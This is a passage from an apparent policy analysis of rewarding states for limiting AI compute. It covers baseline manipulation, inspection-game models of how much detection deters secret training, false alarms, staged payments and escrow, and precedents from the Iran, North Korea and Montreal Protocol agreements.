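Forest payments raise the opposite problem, because an accurate historical baseline can leave a country that already protects its forests with little or no reduction to be paid for. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million for protecting its forests. Guyana was losing only about 0.03% of its forest a year, so it could hardly reduce the rate. The two governments eventually averaged that rate with a figure of 0.52% for developing countries in general, which gave a baseline of 0.275%.

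Critics objected that Guyana could clear forest several times faster than before and still be paid for a reduction. In 2012 its rate of loss was about 0.08%, more than double the historical figure but 71% below the agreed baseline. Defenders replied that a country shouldn't lose support because it had protected its forest before anyone offered to pay, and that roads and mining might have raised the rate anyway. The governments limited the problem by reducing payments as the rate rose and stopping them at 0.1%, an absolute limit that protected Norway better than the baseline did.

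A country with few AI chips could make Guyana's argument by saying that it could build large data centres and deserves a reward for holding back. A payer that agreed would be rewarding a reduction from a level the country had never reached, and many other countries might then announce plans for data centres to claim the same reward.

### Making the baseline harder to inflate

A payer can fix the baseline at a date before talks begin, when the recipient had no reason to inflate its figures. The HFC-23 rules set the date too late. According to UNFCCC's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, the original proposal for crediting these plants dates from July 2003, but the baseline period ran until the end of 2004. This gave plants nearly 18 months to raise the production figure on which their credits would depend. The rule also used each plant's best year,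 so a single year of high production was enough to raise the baseline. An average over several earlier quarters would be much harder to manipulate.

The main objection to an early baseline is that it is unfair to latecomers. If compute doubles every six months, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents today had only 25,000 a year ago. Against that baseline, it would have to switch off more than 75,000 chips before it earned anything. A state that had no chips then could never earn anything, while one whose industry had since shrunk could collect a reward without further effort. Under the Kyoto Protocol, several countries similarly had targets well above the emissions they would have produced anyway. Kollmuss and colleagues found that about 95% of Joint Implementation credits came from countries with a significant surplus of this kind.

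Wherever the date falls, the payer needs records that the recipient can't rewrite. The Russian plants originally reported that they had been destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme began. In 2011 they said this was inaccurate and claimed that they had destroyed none, and different auditors approved the two versions. For AI chips, a payer could collect manufacturers' sales records, cloud invoices and electricity bills directly from the firms that hold them. These records are good evidence of how many chips a company had, but not that it used 66% of them for capabilities research. A company that kept no detailed logs before the talks may have no reliable research baseline, so the payer would do better to base the contract on the number of chips.

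A cap on creditable volume limits what the payer can lose if the baseline is wrong. The payer might credit no more than 20,000 chips, and none that were idle or due for replacement. But an honest state that switches off 30,000 chips would then receive nothing for the last 10,000. Recipients can also come to treat the cap as a target, as happened at the twelve refrigerant plants. The UN panel warned that credits also gave owners a strong reason to keep old plants running past their normal lifetime. An owner of ageing chips might likewise keep them in service until a payer offered to pay for their retirement.

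If payment depends on reaching an absolute level, nobody has to estimate what would otherwise have happened. A payer could borrow a level from published proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would prohibit computing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed. But a recipient already below the level gets paid for doing nothing, while one far above it might have to give up most of its industry to qualify. The sacrifice also grows over time. If a state stays at 20,000 training chips for a year in which it would otherwise have gone from 40,000 to 160,000, it gives up 20,000 chips at the start and 140,000 by the end.

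Governments could avoid individual baselines by auctioning permits for a fixed total amount of compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project's Plan A would cap compute production and sell permits to the highest bidder. Past use would give a company no claim to a permit, so it would gain nothing by inflating its figures. However, developers would pay for what they build instead of being paid to reduce it, and governments would still have to agree on the total.

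Rules on additionality can also discourage governments from acting on their own. The draft HFC-23 rules excluded plants in countries that already required them to destroy all the gas. It makes sense not to pay for compliance with existing law, but the exclusion gives governments a reason to delay such laws. A payer rewarding limits on AI development could reduce this problem by promising to count limits that the recipient enacts after talks begin towards the reward.

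For the state in the running example, an absolute level would probably be the safest condition for payment. The payer would use the historical baseline only to decide whether the state is eligible and how much to offer. It could use outside records to check that the state had about 40,000 chips in training before the talks, and then pay for each quarter in which the state had no more than 20,000, counting any it rented abroad. New purchases would not raise the limit, and retiring old machines would earn nothing unless the total in training fell to 20,000.

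## How certain must the verifier be before a reward is released?

Suppose the payer and the state in the running example agree on an absolute level, so that the state earns $100 million for each quarter in which it has no more than 20,000 chips in training. At the end of a quarter, the inspectors have found nothing wrong. The state may have complied, or the inspectors may have missed something, such as a hidden site too small for a satellite search to find. The payer has to decide whether to release the money without knowing which happened.

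The verifier can mistakenly reward a state that cheated or withhold the reward from one that complied. How much certainty it needs depends on the purpose of the check. A check that only has to make cheating not worth the risk can miss most violations, but one whose clean result has to be good evidence of compliance can miss very few.

### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that could gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and describes its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger think the first such game in the open literature was probably one Dresher published in 1962, which he suggested using to verify a nuclear test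 ban.

These models differ from ordinary quality control because the inspected party plans around the inspector, for example by waiting for the inspector to leave before cheating. The inspector can still make the same two errors as in any statistical test: accusing a party that complied (a false alarm) or clearing one that didn't (a non-detection). For a payer, the first error means withholding money from an honest recipient, and the second means paying a cheat.

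One of Avenhaus and Krieger's simplest cases shows how a reward could affect the decision to cheat. An inspector carries out an inspection at the end of each year, which always reveals any violation, and makes one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspected party chooses in advance when to start cheating, if at all. The inspector's best plan is to choose the date of the visit at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the three quarters. A violation then lasts at most 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months, before the inspector discovers it. The inspected party will comply if the penalty is more than 11/6 times its gain from each quarter of cheating.

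Losing a reward works like a penalty. If each quarter of secret training were worth $50 million to the state, it would comply as long as it stood to lose more than about $92 million by cheating, so a $100 million payment at the end of the year would be enough by itself. But if the surprise visit had only a 50% chance of revealing a violation in progress, the expected duration of a violation would rise to 2⅔ quarters, and the loss needed to deter cheating would rise to $133 million.

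In this example, the inspector can choose the best visiting plan without knowing what the inspected party gains or loses. But whether the plan deters cheating depends on those gains and losses, so the same inspections might deter one state and not another. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted to use a single detection probability for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A payer likewise has to estimate how much this recipient would gain by cheating, and can't just copy a detection standard from another treaty.

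The example includes a year-end inspection that always reveals a violation, which an AI agreement lacks. A hidden cluster might never be found, or might be found only after the recipient had trained the model. A more useful calculation has to allow for cheating that succeeds.

### How much detection deters a secret advance?

Gan makes such a calculation for the leader and the follower in his model of a pause. Each country can keep to the pause or secretly resume development. He assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead and the other doesn't respond. The payoffs below follow from the probabilities and losses he assigns to each outcome.

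| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (*C*) | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other doesn't respond (*T*) | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race openly (*R*) | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by advancing alone. If the verifier detects a secret advance in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat ends up in a race. With a detection probability of *p*, the cheat can therefore expect (1 − *p*)*T* + *pR*. It has no reason to cheat if this is no more than *C*, which gives

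*p* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%.

The figure is low because a country that cheats risks losing much more than it could gain. An undetected advance gives it 0.7 more than complying would, while detection cuts its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

Detection deters a violation only if the other country would respond by racing. With these payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also models his version of an AI Futures Project scenario, where the risks are far higher and a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable. At the same monitoring cost,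 the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Why the required monitoring rises during a pause

The verifier also has to detect a secret advance within the response window, the time after the advance begins in which the other country can still respond. In Gan's model, the leader's window closes when the follower overtakes the leader's paused models, or earlier by however long the leader needs to restart. Catching up takes the follower 12 months at first, twice its initial lag, because about 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The window then shrinks as both countries add chips, even though the gap between their known models stays the same.

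Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings it would produce each month if a country were cheating. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). *mw* must be at least 0.383 for this chance to reach 32%. At the start of the pause, monitoring would need to produce only 0.032 findings a month to meet that threshold, or one every 31 months on average.

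Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country | Less than the 1.5 it gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
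| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would be left that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9.

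A payer that fixes the inspection budget when the agreement is signed would get less deterrence for its money each quarter. If monitoring stayed at 0.032 findings a month, the chance of detecting an advance in time would fall from 32% to 24% after a year and 20% after 18 months.

The dates themselves shouldn't go into a contract. Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and that the dates don't estimate how long a treaty would last. The dates also depend on his assumption that overtaking the leader is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, so the cheating would have failed if only that milestone mattered. The only drawback of monitoring that Gan counts is the resources it uses. A government that also worried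 about exposing secrets would accept less monitoring, and cooperation would end sooner.

Countries that are more alike have less time to cooperate. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries in Gan's model couldn't afford enough monitoring even at the start. But if both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

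### What a reward changes

Gan's model contains no reward. The calculations below add an invented reward, *r*, of 0.5, which the follower receives. This is a third of what each country gains from the pause. The calculations are illustrations rather than results from his paper.

Suppose the payer releases the reward after the check and withholds it if the verifier finds a violation. A recipient that complies gets *C* + *r*. One that cheats gets *T* + *r* if the verifier misses it and *R* if it doesn't. The detection needed falls to

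*p* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* + *r* − *R*) = 0.7 / 2.7 ≈ 26%.

If the payer hands over the same reward at the start and can't recover it, the recipient keeps 0.5 whether or not it complies. The reward therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the requirement stays at 32%.

| Party and arrangement | Complies | Cheats, undetected | Cheats, detected | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, no reward | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
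| Recipient, reward in advance | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Recipient, reward after the check | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Rival country that pays the reward | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 41% |

The last row covers a payer that is one of the two pausing countries and could also cheat. It owes 0.5 if the agreement lasts its full term, but if the verifier exposes its cheating, the agreement collapses and it keeps the money. It therefore loses less from being caught than a country that owed nothing would, and the detection probability needed rises to (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *r* − *R*), or about 41%.

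The payer also gains less from the pause, 1.0 instead of 1.5, so it will fund at most 0.037 findings a month. But deterring it over a 12-month window takes 0.044. If the two countries split the monitoring costs equally, the reward would therefore prevent the agreement from starting.

Escrow can solve part of this problem. If the third party had to pay the recipient whenever the verifier caught the payer cheating, the payer could no longer save money by breaking the agreement, and its requirement would return to 32%. The payer would still be unwilling to fund much monitoring, so the recipient would have to pay a larger share. It could afford to because its own gain has risen to 2.0.

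It would be better for a fund outside the race to pay the reward. The leader's incentives would not change, and the recipient's critical window would fall from 6.9 to 5.4 months. Cooperation could then last until sometime between months 25 and 26, based on Gan's figures for how fast the follower could catch up.

The reward adds to the threat of renewed competition but can't easily replace it. If the leader would never resume competing, a cheater who was caught would lose only the reward, so deterring cheating would require *p* × *r* to be at least 0.7. A reward of 0.5 would be too small even with perfect detection. At 32% detection, the reward would have to be 2.2, nearly the value of the pause itself.

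The value of an undetected advance affects the requirement more than a reward of this size does. If *T* were 4.0 instead of 3.2, the necessary chance of detection would be 50% without the reward and 43% with it. If *T* were 2.8, it would be 17% without the reward and 13% with it. The reward also has to be large compared with what is at stake to lower the requirement much. A reward worth 0.05 would lower it only from 32% to 31%, and $400 million might be worth less than that to a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power. A company whose stakes are mainly commercial would probably respond more to that sum.

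Gan's game also has only one round, in which a country that starts to cheat can't stop. Paying in instalments involves many rounds. The prospect of future payments could make cooperation easier, though false findings and private information could make it harder.

### Why deterrence is not proof

At the 32% threshold, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of getting away with it. The verifier has deterred cheating by making it a poor gamble, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the recipient complied.

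Suppose that before verification, the payer thinks there is a 70% chance the recipient is complying. Out of 100 such recipients, 70 comply and 30 cheat. A verifier that detects 32% of cheats catches between nine and ten of them and clears the other 90 or so recipients. Of those it clears, 70 are complying, so a clean result raises the payer's confidence only from 70% to about 77%.

The payer can be 95% confident in the verifier's clearance only if fewer than four of the 30 cheats are cleared. The verifier would have to catch more than 26 of them, or about 88%. Doing so within 12 months would require a rate of 0.175 findings a month, three times the highest rate that the countries in Gan's model would fund. That rate would cost each country 4.7, but a pause is worth only 1.5 more to each of them than a race.

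| Confidence before the check | After a clean result at 32% detection | Detection needed for 95% confidence | Findings a month over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.245 |
| 70% | 77% | 88% | 0.175 |
| 90% | 93% | 53% | 0.062 |

The starting figure matters a great deal, and the payer has to supply it. A payer that fully trusted Gan's payoffs and expected both countries to cooperate would conclude that 32% detection was enough and that the recipient was almost certainly complying. The 70% reflects doubt on both points, since the recipient may value an advance more than the payer thinks, or may expect the other country to cheat. In Gan's game, a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, even with monitoring, so adequate monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

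Delaying the reward while evidence accumulates would protect the payer's money but not the leader's position. A cheat who kept cheating would become less likely to escape detection over time. But at 0.032 findings a month, a clean record would take about five and a half years to raise the payer's confidence from 70% to 95%, and the follower could overtake the leader in one year. Paying in smaller instalments has the same limitation.

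The payer should release the money when the expected harm from paying a cheat is smaller than the expected harm from refusing an honest recipient. Requiring 95% confidence that the recipient complied therefore makes sense only if paying a cheat is at least 19 times as bad as refusing an honest recipient. At 77% confidence, the payer should release the money unless paying a cheat is more than about 3.4 times as bad.

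If the only harm from paying a cheat is the loss of $100 million, and a wrongful refusal could end an agreement worth much more, 77% certainty may well be enough. It may no longer be enough if a rival government also relies on the certificate when deciding whether to keep its own pause, because that government could lose the lead if the certificate is wrong. The two decisions can use the same inspections but need different standards, so the verifier should report what it checked and how likely it was to miss a violation, as well as whether the recipient passed.

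### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true, which is reasonable for only some kinds of evidence. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspections that count or check items, where they assume no false alarms, from those that rely on measurements, where false alarms are unavoidable. For AI, checking for a broken seal is closer to the first kind. Power readings are measurements, and a re-run of logged work can differ from the original because of ordinary rounding.

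For a given measurement, the verifier can reduce false alarms only by missing more violations. Suppose the random error in a reading is normally distributed, and a violation shifts the reading by two standard deviations of that error. The payer again starts with 70% confidence, and the errors in the four quarterly checks are independent.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Confidence after a clean result | Share of alarms that are false | Chance that an honest recipient gets all four payments |
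|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 79% | 6% | 96% |
| 5% | 64% | 86% | 15% | 81% |
| 10% | 76% | 90% | 23% | 66% |
| 25% | 91% | 95% | 39% | 32% |

The most cautious setting, with 1% false alarms, already detects enough to deter Gan's follower. To reach 95% confidence with the same instrument, the verifier would have to raise false alarms against an honest recipient in one of every four quarters. If the payer withheld the money after each alarm, an honest state would have less than a one-in-three chance of receiving all $400 million. It might reasonably refuse to sign, or demand a larger reward to cover the risk.

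False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a recipient who complies can still lose the reward. If violators lose a reward worth *r* with probability *p*, and compliant recipients lose it at the false-alarm rate *α*, the reward adds only *r*(*p* − *α*) to that incentive. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

In the extended game, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the chance of detection needed from 26% to 28% if the recipient loses only that payment when a false alarm occurs. If the other country also responds to every alarm by restarting development, an honest recipient risks a race as well as the lost payment, and the requirement rises to 33%. That is slightly more than the countries in Gan's model needed with no reward and no false alarms.

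An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone withholds money or restarts a training programme. When Avenhaus and Krieger add false alarms to their games, an investigation settles each one, both sides incur a loss, and the game continues. A second test can help even if it is no better than the first. If the verifier runs two tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, and acts only when both raise an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate falls to 1% and the detection rate to 58%. A single test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a detection rate of 37%. This works only if the two tests fail independently, so the second should use a different kind of evidence.

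However, the investigation uses up part of the response window. A two-month investigation would have the same effect in Gan's model as a two-month delay in restarting, which made cooperation end eight months earlier. The payer loses little by withholding a payment for two months, but a rival government may have to prepare its response before the investigation ends.

*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, describes avoiding false alarms as clearly in both sides' interest. It examines games in which the inspector announces its strategy in advance and the other side believes it. Avenhaus and Krieger report that where false alarms are unavoidable, such a commitment can induce compliance that the inspector couldn't otherwise achieve. Without the commitment, an inspector who expects honesty has a reason to dismiss readings that suggest a violation,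 which gives a recipient who knows this a reason to cheat.

A reward makes it more important for the payer to commit to rules in advance, because the payer no longer has a clear interest in avoiding false alarms. Each false alarm that leads to a refusal saves it $100 million, at least until the recipient walks away. If the payer could choose the alarm threshold after seeing the readings, it could nearly always find a reason not to pay. Before the first inspection, the contract should therefore fix the threshold, the follow-up test and the deadline for that test.

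## In what order should reductions and rewards come?

Each side would rather act second. If the state in the running example switches off 20,000 chips and the payer then refuses to pay, the state has given up three months' use of them, worth about $85 million at Patel's rental price. If the payer pays first and the state keeps training, the payer has little hope of recovering its money from a foreign government. If both sides insist on acting second, neither the reduction nor the payment will happen.

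### Dividing the exchange into steps

The usual remedy is to split the bargain into small exchanges. For simplicity, suppose the state agrees to destroy 20,000 H100s rather than switch them off, and the payer offers $1 billion. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips are worth about $625 million. If the exchange is split into ten steps, the state destroys 2,000 chips at a time and receives $100 million for each batch.

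| Number of equal steps | Most the state can lose by going first | Most the payer can lose by going first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $625 million | $1 billion |
| 4 | $156 million | $250 million |
| 10 | $63 million | $100 million |
| 50 | $13 million | $20 million |

If either side quits after the sixth step, 12,000 chips are gone and the payer has spent $600 million, but neither side has lost more than one step's worth.

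More steps would reduce the possible loss further, but each one needs an inspection. Suppose the payer goes first, each inspection costs $2 million, and there is a 20% chance that the state will at some point take a payment and stop. With *n* steps, the payer's expected cost in millions of dollars is 2*n* + 200/*n*, which is lowest at *n* = 10. Ten steps cost $40 million in inspections and expected losses, compared with $202 million for one step and $104 million for fifty. More steps also take more time, which matters to a payer whose response window is shrinking.

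Splitting the bargain helps only if each step is worth something by itself. A payer who wants less total training gets roughly a tenth of the benefit from each batch of 2,000 chips. But 80 chips are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, so a payer who wants to prevent any such run gets almost nothing from the first nine steps.

The last step is also insecure, because no later step depends on it. Once the state has destroyed its final 2,000 chips, the payer needs nothing more from it and saves $100 million by defaulting. A state that expects this will stop after the ninth step, and a payer that expects the state to stop will default on the ninth payment. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the bargain fails from the start. A payer may care about its reputation, but the recipient would be wise to ask for better security.

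### Escrow, deposits and snapback

Escrow protects the recipient against nonpayment. The payer gives up control of the whole sum before the first chip is switched off, so it can't save money by defaulting at the end. The recipient still has to trust the verifier and the escrow holder. If the holder is a bank that depends on the payer's government for its licence, the payer hasn't fully given up control of the money.

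The escrow contract also needs a rule for cases where the verifier reaches no finding. If the recipient kept inspectors out, the money should stay in escrow. If the payer stopped funding the inspectors so they couldn't work, the recipient should get the money. Without that distinction, either side could gain by obstructing the inspection.

Escrow doesn't protect the payer against a recipient that collects the money and then restarts its chips. A deposit that the recipient forfeits if it breaks the agreement can deter this. Few recipients will want to put down money to receive a reward, so it is simpler for the payer to hold back part of the reward until the agreement ends. In either case, the amount at stake has to exceed what the recipient would gain by restarting.

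Snapback is useful when the reward is relief from a penalty, such as a sanction or an export control, rather than cash. If the recipient cheats, the penalty returns quickly without a new negotiation. Snapback can't take back benefits the recipient has already enjoyed or undo what the recipient did in the meantime.

### Iran, 2013–2015: instalments that both sides honoured

The closest precedent for staged payment by a verified schedule is the interim nuclear deal that Iran and six world powers reached in November 2013. Iran agreed to freeze most of its nuclear programme and to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to nearly 20%. In return it would regain access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen abroad. The White House published the timetable, which USIP's *White House* (2014) reproduces:

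| Date in 2014 | Amount | Specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | |
| 1 March | $450 million | Half of the required dilution complete |
| 7 March | $550 million | |
| 10 April | $550 million | |
| 15 April | $450 million | All of the required dilution complete |
| 14 May | $550 million | |
| 17 June | $550 million | |
| 20 July | $550 million | All commitments fulfilled |

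Every payment also depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. Inspectors gained daily access to the two enrichment plants, which they had previously visited every week or two. Some sanctions relief began on the first day, but the whole package was worth only $6–7 billion. About $100 billion of Iran's foreign holdings stayed blocked or restricted.

The Arms Control Association, which tracked each commitment, lists all eight instalments as completed, though Iran reportedly had difficulty moving some of the money into its own banks. A US summary from July 2014, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), states that the US government and the IAEA both judged that Iran had carried out its commitments. When the talks overran, the two sides added $2.8 billion for the next four months and then $700 million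 a month until June 2015. These sums all work out at about $700 million a month, so the six powers were in effect paying by the month for a freeze that Iran could have ended at any time.

Several features made this easier than an AI agreement would be. The money already belonged to Iran, so no parliament had to vote for it. Inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium. The largest instalment was 13% of the total, and Iran couldn't access the last one until the final day.

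### Iran, 2015–2025: one large exchange, and snapback

The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, put most of the exchange into one step. Iran first had to cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, ship out all but 300 kilograms of its enriched uranium and remove the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had done so. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran Nuclear Deal Implemented* (2016), the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted or waived their nuclear-related sanctions the same day.

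This order protected the states granting sanctions relief, but it did not protect Iran when the United States left the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* notes that the United States cited no evidence of Iranian non-compliance, and that Iran stayed in full compliance for another year. President Trump objected to the deal's terms, including the expiry of its limits and its omission of missiles, rather than to Iran's conduct, so no verifier could have prevented the withdrawal.

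Iran then reversed its own reductions in steps. From May 2019 to January 2020 it announced a new breach about every two months, and said it could undo them all if the sanctions ended. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed limit of 3.67%. Iran had kept its expertise and much of its equipment, so even reductions the IAEA had verified in detail lasted only as long as Iran was willing to maintain them.

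The agreement did contain an unusually strong snapback clause. A participant could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the return of the old sanctions, although they could have vetoed new ones.

The United States tried to use the clause in 2020 and failed, because most other governments held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. France, Germany and Britain successfully triggered it on 28 August 2025, and the old resolutions came back into force on 27 September. By then, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 48 times the agreed limit, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). The procedure took 30 days, but six years had passed since inspectors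 confirmed the first breach. Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reported that Iran responded by announcing it would suspend a new arrangement with the IAEA. A party that uses snapback to withdraw rewards may therefore lose inspections just when it most needs them.

### Iran, 2026: relief before verification

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum, published by Defense News, that put some rewards first. The United States was to allow Iranian oil exports immediately, and to lift its naval blockade within 30 days in proportion to the shipping that Iran let through. Iran was to arrange free passage for commercial ships for 60 days. The memorandum left the dilution of Iran's enriched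 uranium, the end of all sanctions and a $300 billion reconstruction plan to a final deal, which the parties hoped to reach within 60 days.

AP's *Iran deal calls for diluting uranium, opening Strait of Hormuz* argued that the early oil waivers gave away one of Washington's main sources of leverage, and pointed out that in 2015 Iran got oil relief only when the whole deal was complete. The law firm Steptoe (2026) noted that, also in Iran's favour, negotiations on the final deal depended on the United States starting to carry out its early promises, including the release of frozen funds.

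The waiver was a temporary licence that the US Treasury issued on 21 June and that was due to run until 21 August, according to National Law Review's *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict* (2026). The two sides were arguing over shipping routes even before the licence ran into trouble. Ynet's *US offers to unfreeze Iran funds to keep Hormuz open* (2026) cited a report that American officials had discussed releasing $6 billion of frozen money, but that the talks were set back when Iran threatened force against ships that left its approved routes.

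On 7 July, after Iranian forces attacked three tankers, the Treasury revoked the licence. CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* reports that buyers had until 17 July to finish existing deals, with the proceeds going into a blocked account. An American official called the memorandum "entirely performance-based", while Iran's deputy foreign minister said the revocation breached it.

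The early waiver did the United States less harm than critics feared, because Washington could withdraw it after 16 days. At the 2024 rate of about $46 billion a year, Iran's oil exports would have earned about $2 billion in that time, and Iran would have earned some of that from sanctioned sales anyway. A more serious defect was that the two sides had not agreed who would judge compliance. The 2014 instalments depended on IAEA findings, whereas the memorandum provided only for a monitoring mechanism that the two sides had yet to create. Each side could therefore declare the other in breach and act on its own judgment.

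The United States and Iran have not since found an order acceptable to both. In September, The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported talks on a staged exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end its blockade, but neither wanted to give up its leverage first. A Bulgarian report, Стандарт's *Пробив*, described Iran's proposal as a seven-day timetable in which the United States would act first. Mediators cut it to two days, and Iran's foreign minister said it could take two hours. A shorter timetable would expose the first mover for less time, but that would still be the United States, which had not agreed to the plan by late November.

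On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until Washington met all of Iran's seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, while Trump said the blockade made a deal unnecessary. Returning to the 2014 method would also require inspectors. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the IAEA has not visited the three sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and that Iran refuses to readmit the agency while the threat of attack remains.

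### North Korea: oil for a freeze

In its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze nuclear facilities in return for energy aid. Congressional Research Service (2001) lists the benefits as 50,000 tons of heavy oil in 1995, 500,000 tons a year from 1996, and two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, due by 2003. The oil would stop when the first of these reactors was ready. According to KEDO, the consortium that was to build the new reactors, North Korea had to freeze one working reactor, two under construction and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium.

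The annual oil deliveries suited a freeze that North Korea could end at short notice. But the agreement postponed for at least five years both the dismantling of the frozen plants and the hardest check, a special inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and the two new reactors it had been promised were never completed. The freeze had some value because it held at the declared sites for eight years, but the countries providing the rewards had no agreed way to resolve suspicions about undeclared sites.

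A second attempt in February 2007 had clearer phases. North Korea would first shut down its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for a first shipment of oil. *North Koreas Nuclear Weapons Program* describes the next phase, in which North Korea would disable the plants and provide a "complete and correct" declaration in exchange for more energy aid and an end to certain US sanctions. North Korea submitted the declaration in June 2008. The United States lifted some sanctions and later removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

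The two sides had not yet agreed on how to check the declaration. North Korea accepted inspections at Yongbyon but refused to let inspectors take samples, which could have shown how much plutonium it had made. Congressional Research Service's *Assistance to North Korea* (2009) reports that the United States had delivered all 200,000 tons of its promised oil by the second week of December 2008, the month verification talks failed. China and South Korea appeared to be pacing their aid to the progress of disablement, so they had more left to withhold, but this did not save the deal. After the UN condemned a rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea abandoned the talks, restarted its facilities and told inspectors to leave, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009).

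A payer in an AI agreement could make the same mistake by agreeing to pay for a declaration of chips before settling whether inspectors may open the servers, see the sales records and visit undeclared buildings. These rights should be in force before the first payment. North Korea also destroyed the Yongbyon reactor's cooling tower in June 2008, in front of television cameras. The demolition was irreversible, but North Korea could replace what it had destroyed, and within about five years it was running the reactor again with a different cooling system.

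### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Through its Multilateral Fund, richer countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up these chemicals. A committee with equal numbers from both groups approves the money. For large reductions, a country signs a multi-year agreement that sets a maximum consumption for each year and the amount of each payment. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a reviewer can check it against import licences, customs data and factory records.

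To receive a tranche under the Fund's standard agreement, a country must have met its ceiling in every relevant year, and an independent reviewer must normally have verified this. The country must also report on its work so far, show that it has spent more than 20% of the previous tranche, and submit a plan for the next period. Among countries that use only small amounts, the Fund has checked a sample each year.

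A country that exceeds its ceiling loses its right to the next tranche on the agreed date. The committee can restore the money on a new schedule once the country has caught up. It can also deduct a fixed sum for each excess kilogram, weighted by the harm it does to ozone. Some agreements set this at $180, so an excess of 1,000 weighted kilograms would cost $180,000. More recent agreements limit the deduction to the size of the tranche. A small excess therefore delays and reduces the reward without ending the arrangement.

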